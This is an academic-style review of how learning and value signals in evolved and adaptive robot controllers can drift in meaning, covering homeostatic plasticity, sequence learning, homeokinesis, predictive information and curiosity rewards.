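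Batali and Grundy trace this to the early generations, in which no agent had an accurate signal. A perfect prediction doesn't much help an agent that can't tell good states from bad ones, so selection kept any pair of networks that happened to work together. From then on, each network evolved to suit the other's errors. Batali and Grundy conclude that accurate representations brought no benefit in their worlds, but they report no run in which an agent received a perfectly accurate signal, which would have tested this directly.

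### Does the signal work with other behaviour?

If a signal and a behaviour have evolved to suit each other's errors, the signal may be useless or harmful with any other behaviour. But in a rough check using Batali and Grundy's published tables, one signal works better without the distorted predictions it evolved with. If the state-predicting agent in small-world kept its signal but predicted the next state perfectly, it would move to a good state from 10 of the 16 states. With its own distorted predictions, it does so reliably from only 6.

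Their example from mod-inc gives the opposite result. That agent's signal is high only for states 10 and 11. With its distorted predictions, the agent usually chooses well. With perfect predictions, it would have no guidance in nine of the 16 states, because every state it could reach would score zero.

*Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) reports an even clearer case of dependence. Its simulated foragers encounter foods that are mixtures of ingredients, some nutritious and some poisonous. One network learns the value of each ingredient through an evolved plasticity rule, which determines how the network's connections change after each meal. A second network, which evolves but does not learn, uses the estimated value of the food to steer towards or away from it.

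Many successful foragers learned reversed values, high for poison and low for good food, and their steering networks moved them toward whatever had a low value. They did just as well as foragers whose values had the usual signs. But if two foragers with opposite conventions swapped steering networks, both would seek poison.

The researchers also evolved agents that stayed in one place and only had to predict a food's value. These agents consistently evolved much the same plasticity rule:

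Δw = η · x · (R − y)

Here w is the estimated worth of an ingredient, x is the amount of it in the food, R is the food's actual value with some random error, y is the predicted value, and η is the learning rate. The rule raises the estimates when a food turns out better than predicted and lowers them when it turns out worse. Selection for accurate prediction therefore produced accurate estimates, whereas selection for successful foraging only required estimates that the steering network could use. The first stage of the light-seeking experiment also rewarded accuracy directly, and the estimates in that experiment got worse when the steering evolved too.

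Leite, Candadai and Izquierdo, in *Reinforcement learning beyond the Bellman equation*, paired evolved signals with new learners. In their simulations, one network (the actor) learns to balance a pendulum upright by choosing actions that another network (the critic) scores highly. Critics evolved in populations of 160, and selection depended on how well an actor performed after 50 practice episodes with its critic. The researchers compared these critics with conventional ones, which learn to predict the total future reward of an action.

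Twenty evolved critics and twenty conventional ones each trained ten new actors. Scores are negative, and a perfect player would average roughly −130. After 50 episodes, new actors of the same size as the original averaged −260 with evolved critics and −339 with conventional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With a much smaller type of actor, evolved critics did significantly worse, at −962 against −702. After 5,000 episodes, the averages for the smaller actors were −238 and −207, and the difference was no longer significant. The evolved critics were thus partly specialised for the learner they had evolved with, but most of the disadvantage disappeared with more practice. Different critics gave the same actions widely varying scores but pushed the actors in very similar directions. A signal can apparently be idiosyncratic in most respects and still transfer well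 if it is right about the few things that learning uses.

Variety during evolution also helps. Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* describes a study in which David Chalmers evolved learning rules for simple networks with access to the correct answers. The best rules averaged 92 per cent on the 20 tasks they had evolved with and 91.9 per cent on ten new ones. Rules that evolved with fewer tasks did about as well on those tasks but much worse on new ones. A distance estimator that evolved with varied steering might likewise resist drift better.

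### When selection preserves a signal's meaning

Selection can keep a signal useful only if it acts on real success. In Batali and Grundy's worlds, agents reproduced according to the true fitness of the states they reached, whatever their internal signal was. Rohde and Di Paolo removed this outside check when they selected robots by the estimate itself. Even with the check in place, learning can work against selection, because an agent can become good at everything its own signal rewards and still leave no offspring. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that individual learning counteracted evolution in a simulated population until they added a special reward for mating.

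Selection must also keep pace with learning. It acts once per generation, and only on the changes in behaviour that a signal produces within a normal lifetime. If agents later live longer or learn faster, the signal may lead them into behaviour that selection has never tested. When selection can't produce a useful signal, for example because the world changes too quickly, it can produce agents that don't learn from it. For the stationary agents of Giannakakis and colleagues, more frequent changes in the value of foods at first favoured faster learning, but with still more frequent changes the evolved speed of learning fell and eventually reached zero. Very noisy rewards could have the same effect.

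The pressure also has to continue, and a standard calculation from population genetics shows why. Suppose mutation spoils the signal in a fraction u of births, and agents with a spoiled signal leave a fraction s fewer offspring. The share of agents with a spoiled signal then settles at

u / s, if s is greater than u

With u at 0.1 per cent and s at 10 per cent, 1 per cent of agents have a spoiled signal. If innate skill makes the signal less important and s drops to 0.2 per cent, the share rises to half. If s drops below u, spoiled signals take over completely. Good innate behaviour can therefore shield a bad signal. Learning can also hide defects, and Griffioen and colleagues report that it kept poorly adapted agents alive.

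A recent robot simulation shows that a useful signal can lose its purpose, though it concerns communication, not learning. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved pairs of robots that could send each other a one-bit signal while searching for food. In one of three runs in a small arena, the robots used the signal to share information about the food. When they also had a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using the signal, but Montes-Gonzalez tried this condition only once.

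Shielding is most dangerous if the environment later changes and agents have to learn again, because by then their learning signal may be useless. Damoulas and colleagues argue that agents should therefore inherit what to value and learn what to do. Their simulated agents have internal drives, such as an energy level, that actions can raise or lower. In one version, evolution sets the reward for each change in a drive, and the agent learns which actions bring that reward. In another, evolution sets the value of each action directly and the agent doesn't learn.

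The researchers then reversed the effects of all actions every generation, so that whatever had raised a drive now lowered it. After some early fluctuations, populations with an evolved reward regularly produced agents with the maximum score of 20. Populations that inherited action values could not keep up, and their performance dropped suddenly at each reversal even when reversals came only every 600 generations. The reversals did not change what the reward indicated, because the reward depended on the state of the drives. They also prevented any innate habit from replacing learning for long. However, the design made success easy to recognise, because fitness itself measured how well an agent filled its drives and kept them full.

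## Internal stability as the learning signal

In the simulations by Damoulas and colleagues, an evolved part of the agent turned each rise or fall in a drive into a reward. Enactive researchers want to do without any part that scores the agent's behaviour. In their alternative, the agent's connections keep changing while its internal activity is unstable and stop changing once that activity is stable again. If stability coincides with success at the task, an agent that begins to fail will become unstable and keep changing until it succeeds.

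### Ashby's homeostat

The idea goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who built a machine called the homeostat in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position set the current the unit sent to the others. The magnets moved in response to these currents, so a disturbance to one magnet could pass through the other units and return stronger or weaker. When a magnet swung too far from its central position, a switch in that unit moved to its next position and changed how the unit responded to its inputs. Each switch had 25 positions with randomly chosen settings, which gave the machine 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations. The switches kept moving until all four magnets stayed near the centre.

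Ashby's homeostat replaced any setting that made it unstable and kept the first stable one it reached, without comparing one setting with another. He called such a system ultrastable.

He thought that animals adapt in a similar way. Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010) summarise his theory in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*. An animal has essential variables, which are closely related to its survival. Some, such as the amount of oxygen in the blood, can be lethal in themselves, while others, such as heat on the skin, only warn of a threat. When one of these variables goes outside its limits, the animal's organisation changes until the variable is back within them.

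Random switching becomes very slow in large systems. If each of 20 parts has a 50% chance of being right on any try, and all of them have to be right at once, the search takes about a million tries on average. Ashby saw this problem and argued that large systems have to adapt part by part.

### A rule that works only outside a range

In 2000, Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, brought Ashby's idea to evolved neural networks. He used homeostatic plasticity, so a neuron's incoming connections changed only while its activity was outside its set range. Santos and colleagues, whose model follows his closely, give the simplest version of the rule as

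Δwᵢⱼ = δ · ηᵢⱼ · pᵢ · zᵢ · zⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and zᵢ and zⱼ are the outputs of the two neurons. The evolved number ηᵢⱼ, between −0.9 and 0.9, sets the speed and direction of change, and δ damps the change as the connection approaches its maximum or minimum strength. The factor pᵢ is zero while neuron i is within its range and positive or negative outside it. The product zᵢ · zⱼ makes this a Hebbian rule, meaning that the change depends on how active both neurons are at the same time. For each connection, evolution selected this rule, one of two variants of it, or no change.

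Each neuron has its own learning signal, pᵢ, which depends only on that neuron's activity. The signal therefore indicates failure at the task only if failing pushes the neuron out of range.

The rule does not even guarantee that activity will return to the range. Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, points out that Hebbian rules tend to produce positive feedback, in which active neurons strengthen the connections between them and become even more active. Connections can then reach the limits of their strength, so that the network stops changing without becoming stable in the intended sense. Williams notes that homeostatic plasticity is thought to prevent this runaway change in brains.

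### Swapping the left and right sensors

Di Paolo evolved simulated robots with two light sensors, selecting them both for approaching a series of lights and for keeping their neurons in range. He then tested the evolved robots on several hundred more lights and excluded those whose behaviour slowly broke down. In the remaining robots, he swapped the inputs from the left and right sensors, a disruption that had never occurred during their evolution. This was a minimal version of a 1962 human experiment in which a person adapted to spectacles that distorted vision.

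At first the robots could no longer find lights. In most of them, this also pushed neurons out of range, so connections began to change. After long periods of poor performance, some robots went back to seeking lights. Williams reports that around 50 per cent of the robots that had passed the long test recovered, and that recovery took longer the later in a robot's life the swap occurred. Robots also eventually adapted to large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

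The result is striking because the robots were never told that they were moving the wrong way. But Williams doubts that the task was hard enough to show real adaptation to swapped sensors. Before the swap, the robots approached the light smoothly using both sensors. Afterwards, the recovered robots moved towards it in a series of loops, which a robot can do with only one sensor and without distinguishing left from right. The robots recovered the ability to reach lights, but perhaps by finding an easier method that the swap does not affect.

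Williams describes a reimplementation by Balaam that supports this doubt. Its robots recovered less often than those in the original. Balaam also generated networks of the same size at random and found that almost 10 per cent of them sought light without any evolution. Even undirected changes to the connections would therefore produce a light-seeking network fairly often.

### What stability indicates about success

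Coming across a good network is not enough, because the changes also have to stop there. Suppose a robot rewires itself at random, like the homeostat, and stops at the first stable wiring. Let q be the share of wirings that seek light, s₁ the chance that a light-seeking wiring is stable, and s₀ the chance that any other wiring is stable. The probability that the robot ends up seeking light is then

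q · s₁ / (q · s₁ + (1 − q) · s₀)

We assume that q is 10 per cent, following Balaam, and that s₁ is 90 per cent. If the other wirings are stable just as often, the robot ends up seeking light 10 per cent of the time, the same as by chance. That probability rises to one half if s₀ is 10 per cent, and to about 91 per cent if s₀ is 1 per cent. Real Hebbian changes are not random jumps, so these figures do not explain Di Paolo's recovery rate, but they do show that making failure unstable matters at least as much as making success stable.

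Di Paolo's selection acted directly on only one of these two conditions. It raised s₁ by favouring robots that sought light while remaining stable. A robot whose neurons stayed in range whatever it did could score just as well, because it never had to recover from a disruption during evolution. Some evolved robots became unstable when they lost the light, but selection had not required this.

In a later extension of the method, the robots spend half their trials with lights and half in complete darkness, and they score well if their neurons' activity stays in range with the lights but leaves it in the dark. The neurons also have a strongly negative resting level, so without input their activity tends to sink below the range and their connections start to change. Every trial begins with random connection strengths, so a robot has to organise its own network before it can find anything.

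Robots that evolved in this way coped much better with random starting connections and unfamiliar changes to their bodies than robots with the simpler design. The simpler robots sometimes learned to seek lights, but they failed from many starting points, and their neurons were mostly in range whether they succeeded or not. Their stability was almost useless as a sign of success from the start, so this was not a case of drift, but it shows that a network can become stable without doing its task.

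Selection for instability in the dark would also not necessarily make other kinds of failure unstable. For example, a robot that circled a lamp at a distance, as the robot in the 2006 drift experiment did, would still receive light.

Santos and colleagues included the sensor swap in the evolution of their robot. The robot has a network of three neurons and lives for 15,000 seconds, and its sensors change places every 250 seconds. To score well, it must always seek light and stay stable when its vision is normal. When its vision is swapped, it must fail to seek light and be unstable in the first half of its life, then seek light and be stable in the second half.

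In the best evolved robot, light seeking with swapped sensors rose steadily from almost nothing during the first 10,000 seconds. Stability improved mainly between 5,000 and 10,000 seconds, because neural activity had to move back some distance before it entered the stable range. By the end, the robot could seek lights with either sensor arrangement and switch between them without becoming unstable. Its neural activity with normal vision had also changed, although it still reached the light. Evolution can therefore produce a reliable link between stability and success, at least in one small network, but it did so here because the experimenters specified both when the robot should be stable and when it should be unstable.

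The link between stability and good behaviour can also change during a robot's life. Whether a neuron stays in range depends on its connections, on what the sensors detect and on how the robot moves. Plasticity changes the connections directly, and through them how the robot moves and what its sensors detect. A network may therefore reach a new wiring in which bad behaviour is stable. The meaning of stability would then have drifted, even though the acceptable range stayed the same.

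Research on biological circuits raises a similar difficulty. Stolting and Beer (2025) note in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties* that homeostatic plasticity keeps neurons' average activity moderate, but that behaviour often depends on stricter conditions. For example, an average leaves out timing. Two neurons that are each active half the time have the same averages whether they fire together or in turn, but if they control opposing muscles, the limb will move properly only when they fire in turn.

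### Two stable regions and a changing preference

An agent with a single acceptable range can have only one kind of stability. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) gave a robot two such ranges to study how an agent might form a preference and later change it. They define a preference as how strongly an agent sticks to a choice when conditions vary.

The robot has separate sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Each of its internal neurons has two acceptable regions of activity, a low one from 0.15 to 0.4 and a high one from 0.6 to 0.85. The researchers arbitrarily assigned the low region to A and the high region to B in half of these neurons, and did the reverse in the other half. Robots scored well if they approached the right light while their neurons were in the regions for that light. When both lights were present during evolution, the wrong one flickered.

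The plasticity rule is simpler than in the earlier model:

Δwᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ · zⱼ · p(zᵢ)

Here ηᵢⱼ is never negative, and p is positive when neuron i needs more activity to reach the nearer region and negative when it needs less. Changes therefore always push activity towards one of the two regions, which avoids the runaway feedback that worried Williams.

After evolution, the researchers showed one successful robot 100 pairs of lights in succession, with neither light flickering. The robot always went to one of the two lights. It chose the same kind of light for long periods and changed its preference only four times. When the researchers switched off plasticity after the 20th or the 50th pair, the robot kept its current preference for the rest of the test.

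To test how firm a preference was, they repeatedly restarted the robot from the same internal state with the lights in different positions. At some points in the sequence, it approached the same kind of light for almost every arrangement of the lights, while at others its choice depended on their positions. The positions also affected how often the preference changed, which was on average 1.16 times per 100 pairs when the lights were placed at random and 0.25 times when each new pair was in the same position relative to the robot.

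One test showed that a preference could override behaviour that evolution had selected for. While the robot was heading for light A, the researchers removed A and left only B. During evolution, robots had gained fitness by approaching any light that appeared alone, but this robot usually ignored B. Iizuka and Di Paolo see this as strong evidence that the robot itself sustained the preference. An engineer who wanted a robot that visits every available light would call the same behaviour a failure. Whether the robot had gained or lost a goal depends on the standard one applies and cannot be determined from its internal regions.

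The regions also did not always match the robot's behaviour. When it approached B, one or two of its internal neurons sometimes stayed in the region for A. Robots whose regions matched their behaviour well were hard to evolve, and the study analyses only one. The study shows that a lasting but changeable preference can arise without a dedicated module, but not how often this happens.

### A circuit that chooses the goal

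For contrast, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, built an agent to illustrate the wrong approach. It moves left and right beneath falling circles and diamonds, and must catch circles when an external signal is 0 and diamonds when it is 1. The best evolved agents had a success rate of over 85 per cent across a fairly wide range of sizes.

The researchers then replaced the external signal with a circuit of two neurons that oscillates while the agent sees nothing. When an object comes into view, the circuit settles into a high or a low state, depending on where it was in its cycle, and this state becomes the instruction. The agent now catches some circles and diamonds and avoids others, which an observer might call capricious. In a loose sense, the agent sets its own goals, and its choices depend on both its internal state and its surroundings.

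Di Paolo and Iizuka reject this as a model of autonomy. The circuit could just as well send its instructions by remote control from another room, and the agent would then plainly be under external control. Putting the circuit inside the agent's body doesn't change their relationship. They conclude that "autonomy is not a function" that a designer can add, because it depends on how the whole system is organised. In the preference model, by contrast, the goal changes through the same neurons and connections that steer the robot.

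This is a reasonable criticism of the circuit as a model of autonomy, but it doesn't establish which design is less prone to drift. The self-instructing agent doesn't learn, so its circuit only selects a goal. When a signal does guide learning, separating the judge from the agent can help prevent drift. A separate judge with its own view of the lamp would have kept the light-seeking robot from drifting.

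It is also debatable whether the homeostatic robots learn without a judge, because the acceptable ranges are fixed standards and learning depends on whether activity meets them. The proposal for an all-purpose value system based on homeostatic plasticity uses much the same mechanism as Di Paolo's robots, but explicitly presents it as a value system. Its simulated forager lives among food sources that can be nourishing or poisonous. Encounters that matter for the forager's success change its connections, and these changes determine which strategy it follows. The central judge of success is gone, and each neuron has its own narrow standard instead.

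### Value as self-maintenance

Di Paolo and Iizuka acknowledge that the two regions in the preference model are arbitrary, and that only the robot's evolutionary history connects them to the lights. They would prefer an agent whose regions came from its own activity. Here the enactive account goes beyond Ashby's, because it ties value to the survival of a self-sustaining process.

Di Paolo and colleagues describe such a process as a network in which every part depends on other parts, though the network may also need things from outside, such as food. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the enzymes and the membrane that those reactions need to continue. The process is precarious because its parts would run down if the network stopped operating. On this view, sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps keep it alive.

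The robots do not have values in this full sense. Their bodies and sensors last just as long even if their neurons go out of range or they never reach a light. By contrast, an animal that stops feeding eventually loses the energy its neurons need to work. It can't learn to survive without food, so survival is a standard that its behaviour can't redefine.

An animal senses particular quantities that usually go with survival, rather than survival itself, and its behaviour can change what those quantities indicate. The human urge to breathe, for example, comes mostly from rising carbon dioxide in the blood and much less from falling oxygen. Swimmers who breathe rapidly before a dive remove a lot of carbon dioxide but store little extra oxygen. The urge then comes later than usual, and some swimmers lose consciousness before they feel it. Their sensors still work normally, but after the rapid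 breathing, the absence of an urge no longer means there is enough oxygen.

Another objection, to the definition itself, is that people value many things that do nothing for their survival, and some knowingly risk their lives for others. Iizuka and Di Paolo set aside human cases with conflicting values, and they mention autoimmune disease as a difficulty for the idea that living things always strive to preserve themselves. Enactive researchers can reply that a body is only one kind of self-sustaining process. Di Paolo and Iizuka allow for others at higher levels, including social interaction, so something could have value for a relationship or a way of life without helping the body.

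That reply broadens the account but makes it less definite. A smoking habit may also sustain itself, because each cigarette relieves one craving and helps to bring on the next. The cigarette has positive value for the habit and negative value for the body. A craving that has come to track what sustains the habit has drifted by the body's standard but is accurate by the habit's. One therefore has to decide which process the signal is supposed to serve before saying whether it has gone wrong.

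## Learning from correlations and predictions that behaviour itself produces

Even the homeostatic robots had a standard to meet, because each neuron had an acceptable range of activity. Other learners have only the regularities in what they sense. They change, for example, when one signal regularly comes before another or when the next reading is hard to predict. Their own movements help produce these regularities, which can make such learners drift more than any others, although in some the loop through behaviour keeps learning steady.

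### An early cue that replaces a reflex

A reflex always comes late. A hand pulls back from a hot stove only once it hurts, although the heat was noticeable earlier. Bernd Porr and Florentin Wörgötter designed learning rules that connect such early cues to movement, so that a robot can act before its reflex has to. Porr and Wörgötter, in *Strongly improved stability and faster convergence of temporal sequence learning* (2006), use the rule

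dρⱼ/dt = μ · uⱼ · du₀/dt

Here u₀ is the signal that triggers the reflex, uⱼ is the early cue, ρⱼ is the strength of the connection from the cue to the movement, and μ is the learning rate. Filters prolong each signal, so a brief cue is still fading when the reflex signal starts to rise. uⱼ and du₀/dt are then both positive, so the connection grows. If the cue comes after the reflex signal, the connection weakens. The cue passes through several filters of different durations, each with its own connection, because the delay before the reflex can vary.

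Once the early movement prevents the reflex, u₀ stays constant, so du₀/dt is zero and the connections stop changing, however strong the cue is. The changes also become smaller as learning approaches this point. If the learned movement cancels half of a disturbance, the reflex signal is half as strong and the next change is half as large. If every encounter halved the remaining reflex signal, less than 1 per cent would remain after seven encounters.

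Porr and Wörgötter tested the rule on a simulated robot that collects "food disks", which give off a sound the robot can detect from a distance. The robot also has a touch detector on each side. When one side touches a disk, a reflex turns the robot towards the disk's centre. The reflex signal is the difference between the two detectors, so a head-on contact produces no signal. Without noise, a single contact could be enough for the robot to learn to steer by sound.

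In this kind of learning, behaviour also changes the learning signal, but the change tends to correct mistakes. A robot that has learned to turn too far left will touch the next disk off-centre, and the resulting reflex signal weakens the left turn. In a real robot with a camera, noise and inertia kept the reflex signal from ever quite reaching zero, but the connections stayed near their best values for hours. For a motorised arm, Porr and Wörgötter treated deviations of up to 1 degree as zero, much as homeostatic plasticity does not respond to activity within its range, and the connections settled after about four trials.

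### When the connections keep changing

An older rule, from Porr and Wörgötter (2003), in *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning*, looks almost the same:

dρⱼ/dt = μ · uⱼ · dv/dt, where v = ρ₀u₀ + Σₖ ρₖuₖ

The difference is that v is the robot's whole motor output, including the cues' own contribution, so a cue can keep changing its own connection after the reflex stops. With one filter and very slow learning, these changes cancel over each pulse. The net change is proportional to the integral of u · du/dt, which is half the difference between u² at the end of the pulse and at the start, and u² is zero at both times. With faster learning, the changes no longer cancel, and a strong connection strengthens itself.

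In the food-disk simulation, this destroyed behaviour that a robot had already learned. The robot drove to the disks at first, but the sound changed constantly as the robot moved, and these changes kept altering the connections until their sign reversed. The robot then turned away from the disks, more and more strongly, and never touched one again.

The reflex signal is zero both when the robot hits a disk head-on and when it touches no disk at all. A zero signal meant success while the robot was seeking disks and complete failure once it was avoiding them. The newer rule prevents this drift from seeking to avoiding, but it could not correct a robot that had come to avoid disks for some other reason, because nothing would trigger the reflex and the robot's behaviour would stay the same.

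Porr and Wörgötter also used the older rule in a real robot that backs away when it hits an obstacle. The robot learned to avoid collisions using two range finders that detect obstacles about 15 centimetres away. In one run the last collision came after 85 seconds, but the connections kept changing slowly afterwards. When the robot approaches a wall at an angle, one range finder responds before the other, and the rule learns this sequence too. In *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex* (2002), Porr and Wörgötter expect these changes to end in a stable state. Their longer 2003 paper limits this expectation to very simple paths such as circles, but reports that the connections never grew out of control, even in long runs.

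Some of these robots avoided collisions by stopping or rocking back and forth in front of an obstacle. Porr and Wörgötter accept this behaviour because the goal was only to avoid obstacles. Someone who wanted the robot to explore would not accept it, and the collision sensors would not detect the problem.

The newer rule is more stable partly because a designer must choose its reflex signal in advance. Under the older rule, any input can become the reference for the others, and a learned reaction can in turn become a reflex that still earlier cues replace. Porr and Wörgötter correctly stress that nothing in the robot's environment evaluates it. But they also call the reflex input an error signal, and whoever built the reflex decided what counts as an error, so the newer rule relies more on built-in evaluation than the older one does.

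### Habits that simplify what a robot senses

Learned behaviour can also make further learning easier. Verschure, Voegtlin and Douglas (2003), in *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots*, studied robots that had to visit targets and avoid collisions. Their controller has three layers:

- The reactive layer contains built-in reflexes for avoiding collisions and approaching targets.
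- The adaptive layer learns which sights go with collisions or targets. It also produces an expected sight, and a running average called D measures how far this differs from what the robot actually sees.
- The contextual layer stores sequences of sights and actions that led to a target, and later repeats them. It operates only while D is below a threshold.

No connection runs from the contextual layer back to the adaptive layer, so if switching on the contextual layer affects what the adaptive layer learns, it can only do so through the robot's movements and surroundings.

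The researchers simulated 1,000 robots with the contextual layer enabled and 1,000 with it disabled. Each robot went through two cycles, in which the targets gave off a signal for 2,000 time steps and then no signal for 5,000. In the second cycle, robots with the contextual layer found far more targets per collision. Their movements were also more regular, and they sensed less variety. The table reports variety as entropy, which is higher when there are more possibilities and they occur more evenly.

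| Measure | Contextual layer disabled | Contextual layer enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of positions visited | 15.1 | 14.2 |
| Entropy of sensor states | 7.95 | 6.80 |
| Average change in connection strengths | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Oscillations of D around the threshold | 6.31 | 3.86 |

If these entropies are in bits, the fall from 7.95 to 6.80 is equivalent to going from about 250 equally common sensor states to about 110. The adaptive layer then has less to learn, so D stays low and the contextual layer stays on. This keeps the robot on its familiar routes. The effect on the connections is small, about 8 per cent, but statistically clear.

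In another test, Verschure and colleagues froze the adaptive layer when the robot stored its first successful sequence. The robot could still store and repeat sequences, but it performed much worse, moved more variably and had a higher D. To perform well, its perception had to keep adapting to its new habits. In Rohde and Di Paolo's robots, by contrast, distance estimates were better when the steering stopped changing. Their estimators changed only through random mutation and selection, whereas the adaptive layer could adjust continuously to what the robot currently saw.

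The experiments with a real robot gave similar results. The arena had yellow walls, coloured patches on the floor and lights as targets. With the contextual layer disabled, the robot mostly followed the walls and reached the lights by chance. With it enabled, the robot used the patches to return to places where it had found light.

The benefit depends on D changing its meaning. A low D indicates that the robot can recognise most of the arena when it wanders widely, but only what lies along its routes when it follows a few of them. This semantic drift is useful because the robot stores a route only after the route has led to a target. D contains no information about whether the targets are still there. It stayed low when they gave off no signal, and it would presumably stay low if someone removed them.

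### Keeping prediction from rewarding inactivity

A robot that chose its actions only to make its sensor readings predictable could succeed by standing still. In 1999, Ralf Der and colleagues proposed homeokinesis, a principle in which the goal is predictable movement rather than the constant state sought in homeostasis.

In *Sensor Evolution In A Homeokinetic System*, Labusch and Polani use a simple version of homeokinesis. Their simulated agents adjust both their predictions and their steering to reduce prediction error. They make small regular variations in their motor commands to detect how movement affects this error. Evolution set the learning rates and the size of these variations, and agents that predicted well but ran out of energy died. The method assumes that sensor readings change smoothly. When an agent's attention switched to another object, or the researchers moved the agent,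 the readings jumped, and the steering parameters sometimes grew without limit. The researchers removed the agents in which this happened.

Martius, Hesse and colleagues (2006), in *Self-exploration in a DS Approach to Early Robot Development*, build a reason to move into the learning signal itself. For a robot with one sensor, the quantity that learning tries to reduce is

E = (ξ / L)²

where ξ is the prediction error and L is how strongly a small change in the current reading affects the next one. (With several sensors, L is a matrix.) Suppose a resting robot has a tiny error of 0.01 but also an L of only 0.01. Its E is 1. A moving robot with an error of 0.1 and an L of 1 has an E of 0.01, so it does better although its predictions are ten times worse. Raising L amplifies small changes and eventually makes movement chaotic, which increases the prediction error. The robot therefore ends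 up somewhere between rest and chaos.

### Cognitive deprivation

A robot that repeats a few movements trains its predictions on those movements alone. Martius and colleagues call the result cognitive deprivation. Suppose a two-wheeled robot predicts the speed of its left wheel as

predicted speed = a · (left motor command) + b · (right motor command)

The correct values are a = 1 and b = 0. But if the robot only drives straight ahead, both commands are always equal, and any values that add up to 1, such as a = b = 0.5, predict perfectly. If the robot then turns on the spot, the commands are 1 and −1, and with a = b = 0.5 it predicts a speed of 0 when the true speed is 1. Straight driving provides no evidence against these wrong values, so small random errors in learning can gradually move a and b away from the correct ones.

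In one experiment, a fixed controller drove a two-wheeled robot for the first 4,550 time steps, and the robot's internal model degenerated. When the controller then began to learn too, the robot's movements became more varied and the model recovered.

*From Motor Babbling to Purposive Actions* (Der and Martius, 2006) says that its approach "explicitly avoids" this kind of deprivation. Martius and colleagues also describe a spherical robot that moves by shifting weights inside its shell. In a round basin, the robot settled into stable rolling patterns and its model suffered deprivation before new movements restored it. Their results suggest that the approach limits how long deprivation lasts rather than preventing it, which may be enough if the robot doesn't urgently need the missing knowledge.

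A robot with a good model of its own movements could subtract their effects from its sensor readings and keep only what comes from outside. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*, looked for this solution in simulated light-seeking robots whose motors interfered with their light sensors. Their ten-neuron networks could have predicted the interference, but the robots tended to evolve ways of moving that controlled it instead. Some even came to depend on the interference, which shows that behaviour can rely on the self-caused part of a signal. The robots did not learn during their lives, so the study leaves open whether a learner would benefit from subtracting that part.

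### Rewarding varied but predictable experience

Predictive information also combines variety with predictability. In full, it measures how much the whole history of an agent's readings reveals about all its future readings. Since nobody can calculate that for a real robot, researchers usually compare each reading with the next one:

I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

The first term is the entropy of the readings. The second is the uncertainty about the next reading when the current one is known. If a sensor with four possible readings always gives the same one, both terms are 0. If it gives all four at random, both are 2 bits, and the difference is 0. If it runs through all four in a fixed order, the difference is 2 bits, the maximum.

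In *Higher coordination with less control* (Zahedi, Ay and Der, 2010), chains of simulated robots directly maximised predictive information, with no communication between the robots. Robots that maximised it separately for each wheel moved in a more coordinated way than those that maximised it for each whole robot. In *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013), a related rule led a simulated humanoid robot to develop a wide variety of movements that depended on its body and surroundings.

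To calculate the quantity, each controller in the chain keeps a table of the estimated probability of each next reading, given the current reading and the action. It starts by treating all next readings as equally likely and updates only the entries for actions it takes. An action it has never tried therefore appears to have random results. This gives the controller little reason to try the action, and the estimate stays wrong until it does. Because the learning rates also decline with experience, early habits can have a lasting influence.

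Predictive information is not inherently tied to any particular task. In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) investigated whether adding it to an ordinary task reward helps learning in three simulated tasks. They gave it a fixed weight of up to a few per cent of the maximum reward in the first two tasks and up to 25 per cent in the third.

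The first task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it there. Success requires steady readings, which rewarding predictive information discourages. Giving this reward a small weight sped up early learning but brought no significant improvement. Rewarding entropy alone worked better. In the next task, a six-legged robot had to walk as far as possible, using a controller already well suited to walking. Adding the reward for predictive information had no noticeable effect.

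In the third task, a six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled enclosure and earned no task reward until it was outside. The table gives the approximate number of learning updates before it got 5 metres beyond the walls.

| Height of walls | Task reward only | With 1 per cent predictive information |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 10 cm | 1,100 | 350 |
| 20 cm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The additional reward helped more when escape was harder. By the end of training, however, robots with the additional reward did no better than the others, and in some cases worse. Entropy alone gave similar results, so the early benefit may have come mainly from variety. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that they cannot generally recommend adding the two rewards in this way.

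Semantic drift could explain the pattern. Inside the enclosure, more varied movement makes the robot more likely to find a way out by chance. Once it can escape and run, extra variety may only slow it down. The same rise in predictive information would then indicate progress early in training and wasted effort later. A simpler explanation is that a permanent bonus for anything other than distance will pull the final behaviour away from the fastest escape. Distinguishing the two would require measuring how predictive information correlates with task reward at different stages of training.

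The researchers now favour reducing the weight of the additional reward over time. They avoided this at first because they wanted the motivation to last for the robot's whole life.

### Curiosity rewards

An agent receives a curiosity reward when it encounters something it cannot yet predict. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1990 to use prediction error as the reward. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later rewarded learning progress, which depends on how prediction error changes as the agent learns.

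These rewards are supposed to change as the agent learns. If a room remained as rewarding on the hundredth visit as on the first, the agent would have no reason to leave it. But what a high reward for prediction error indicates also changes. Suppose the error in one room starts at 1 and halves with each visit, while another room contains only a coin toss. If the agent codes heads as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. The reward in the learnable room is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and from the fourth visit on it is lower than the reward for the coin. The higher reward therefore marks the learnable room at first, but later marks the room where there is nothing to learn.

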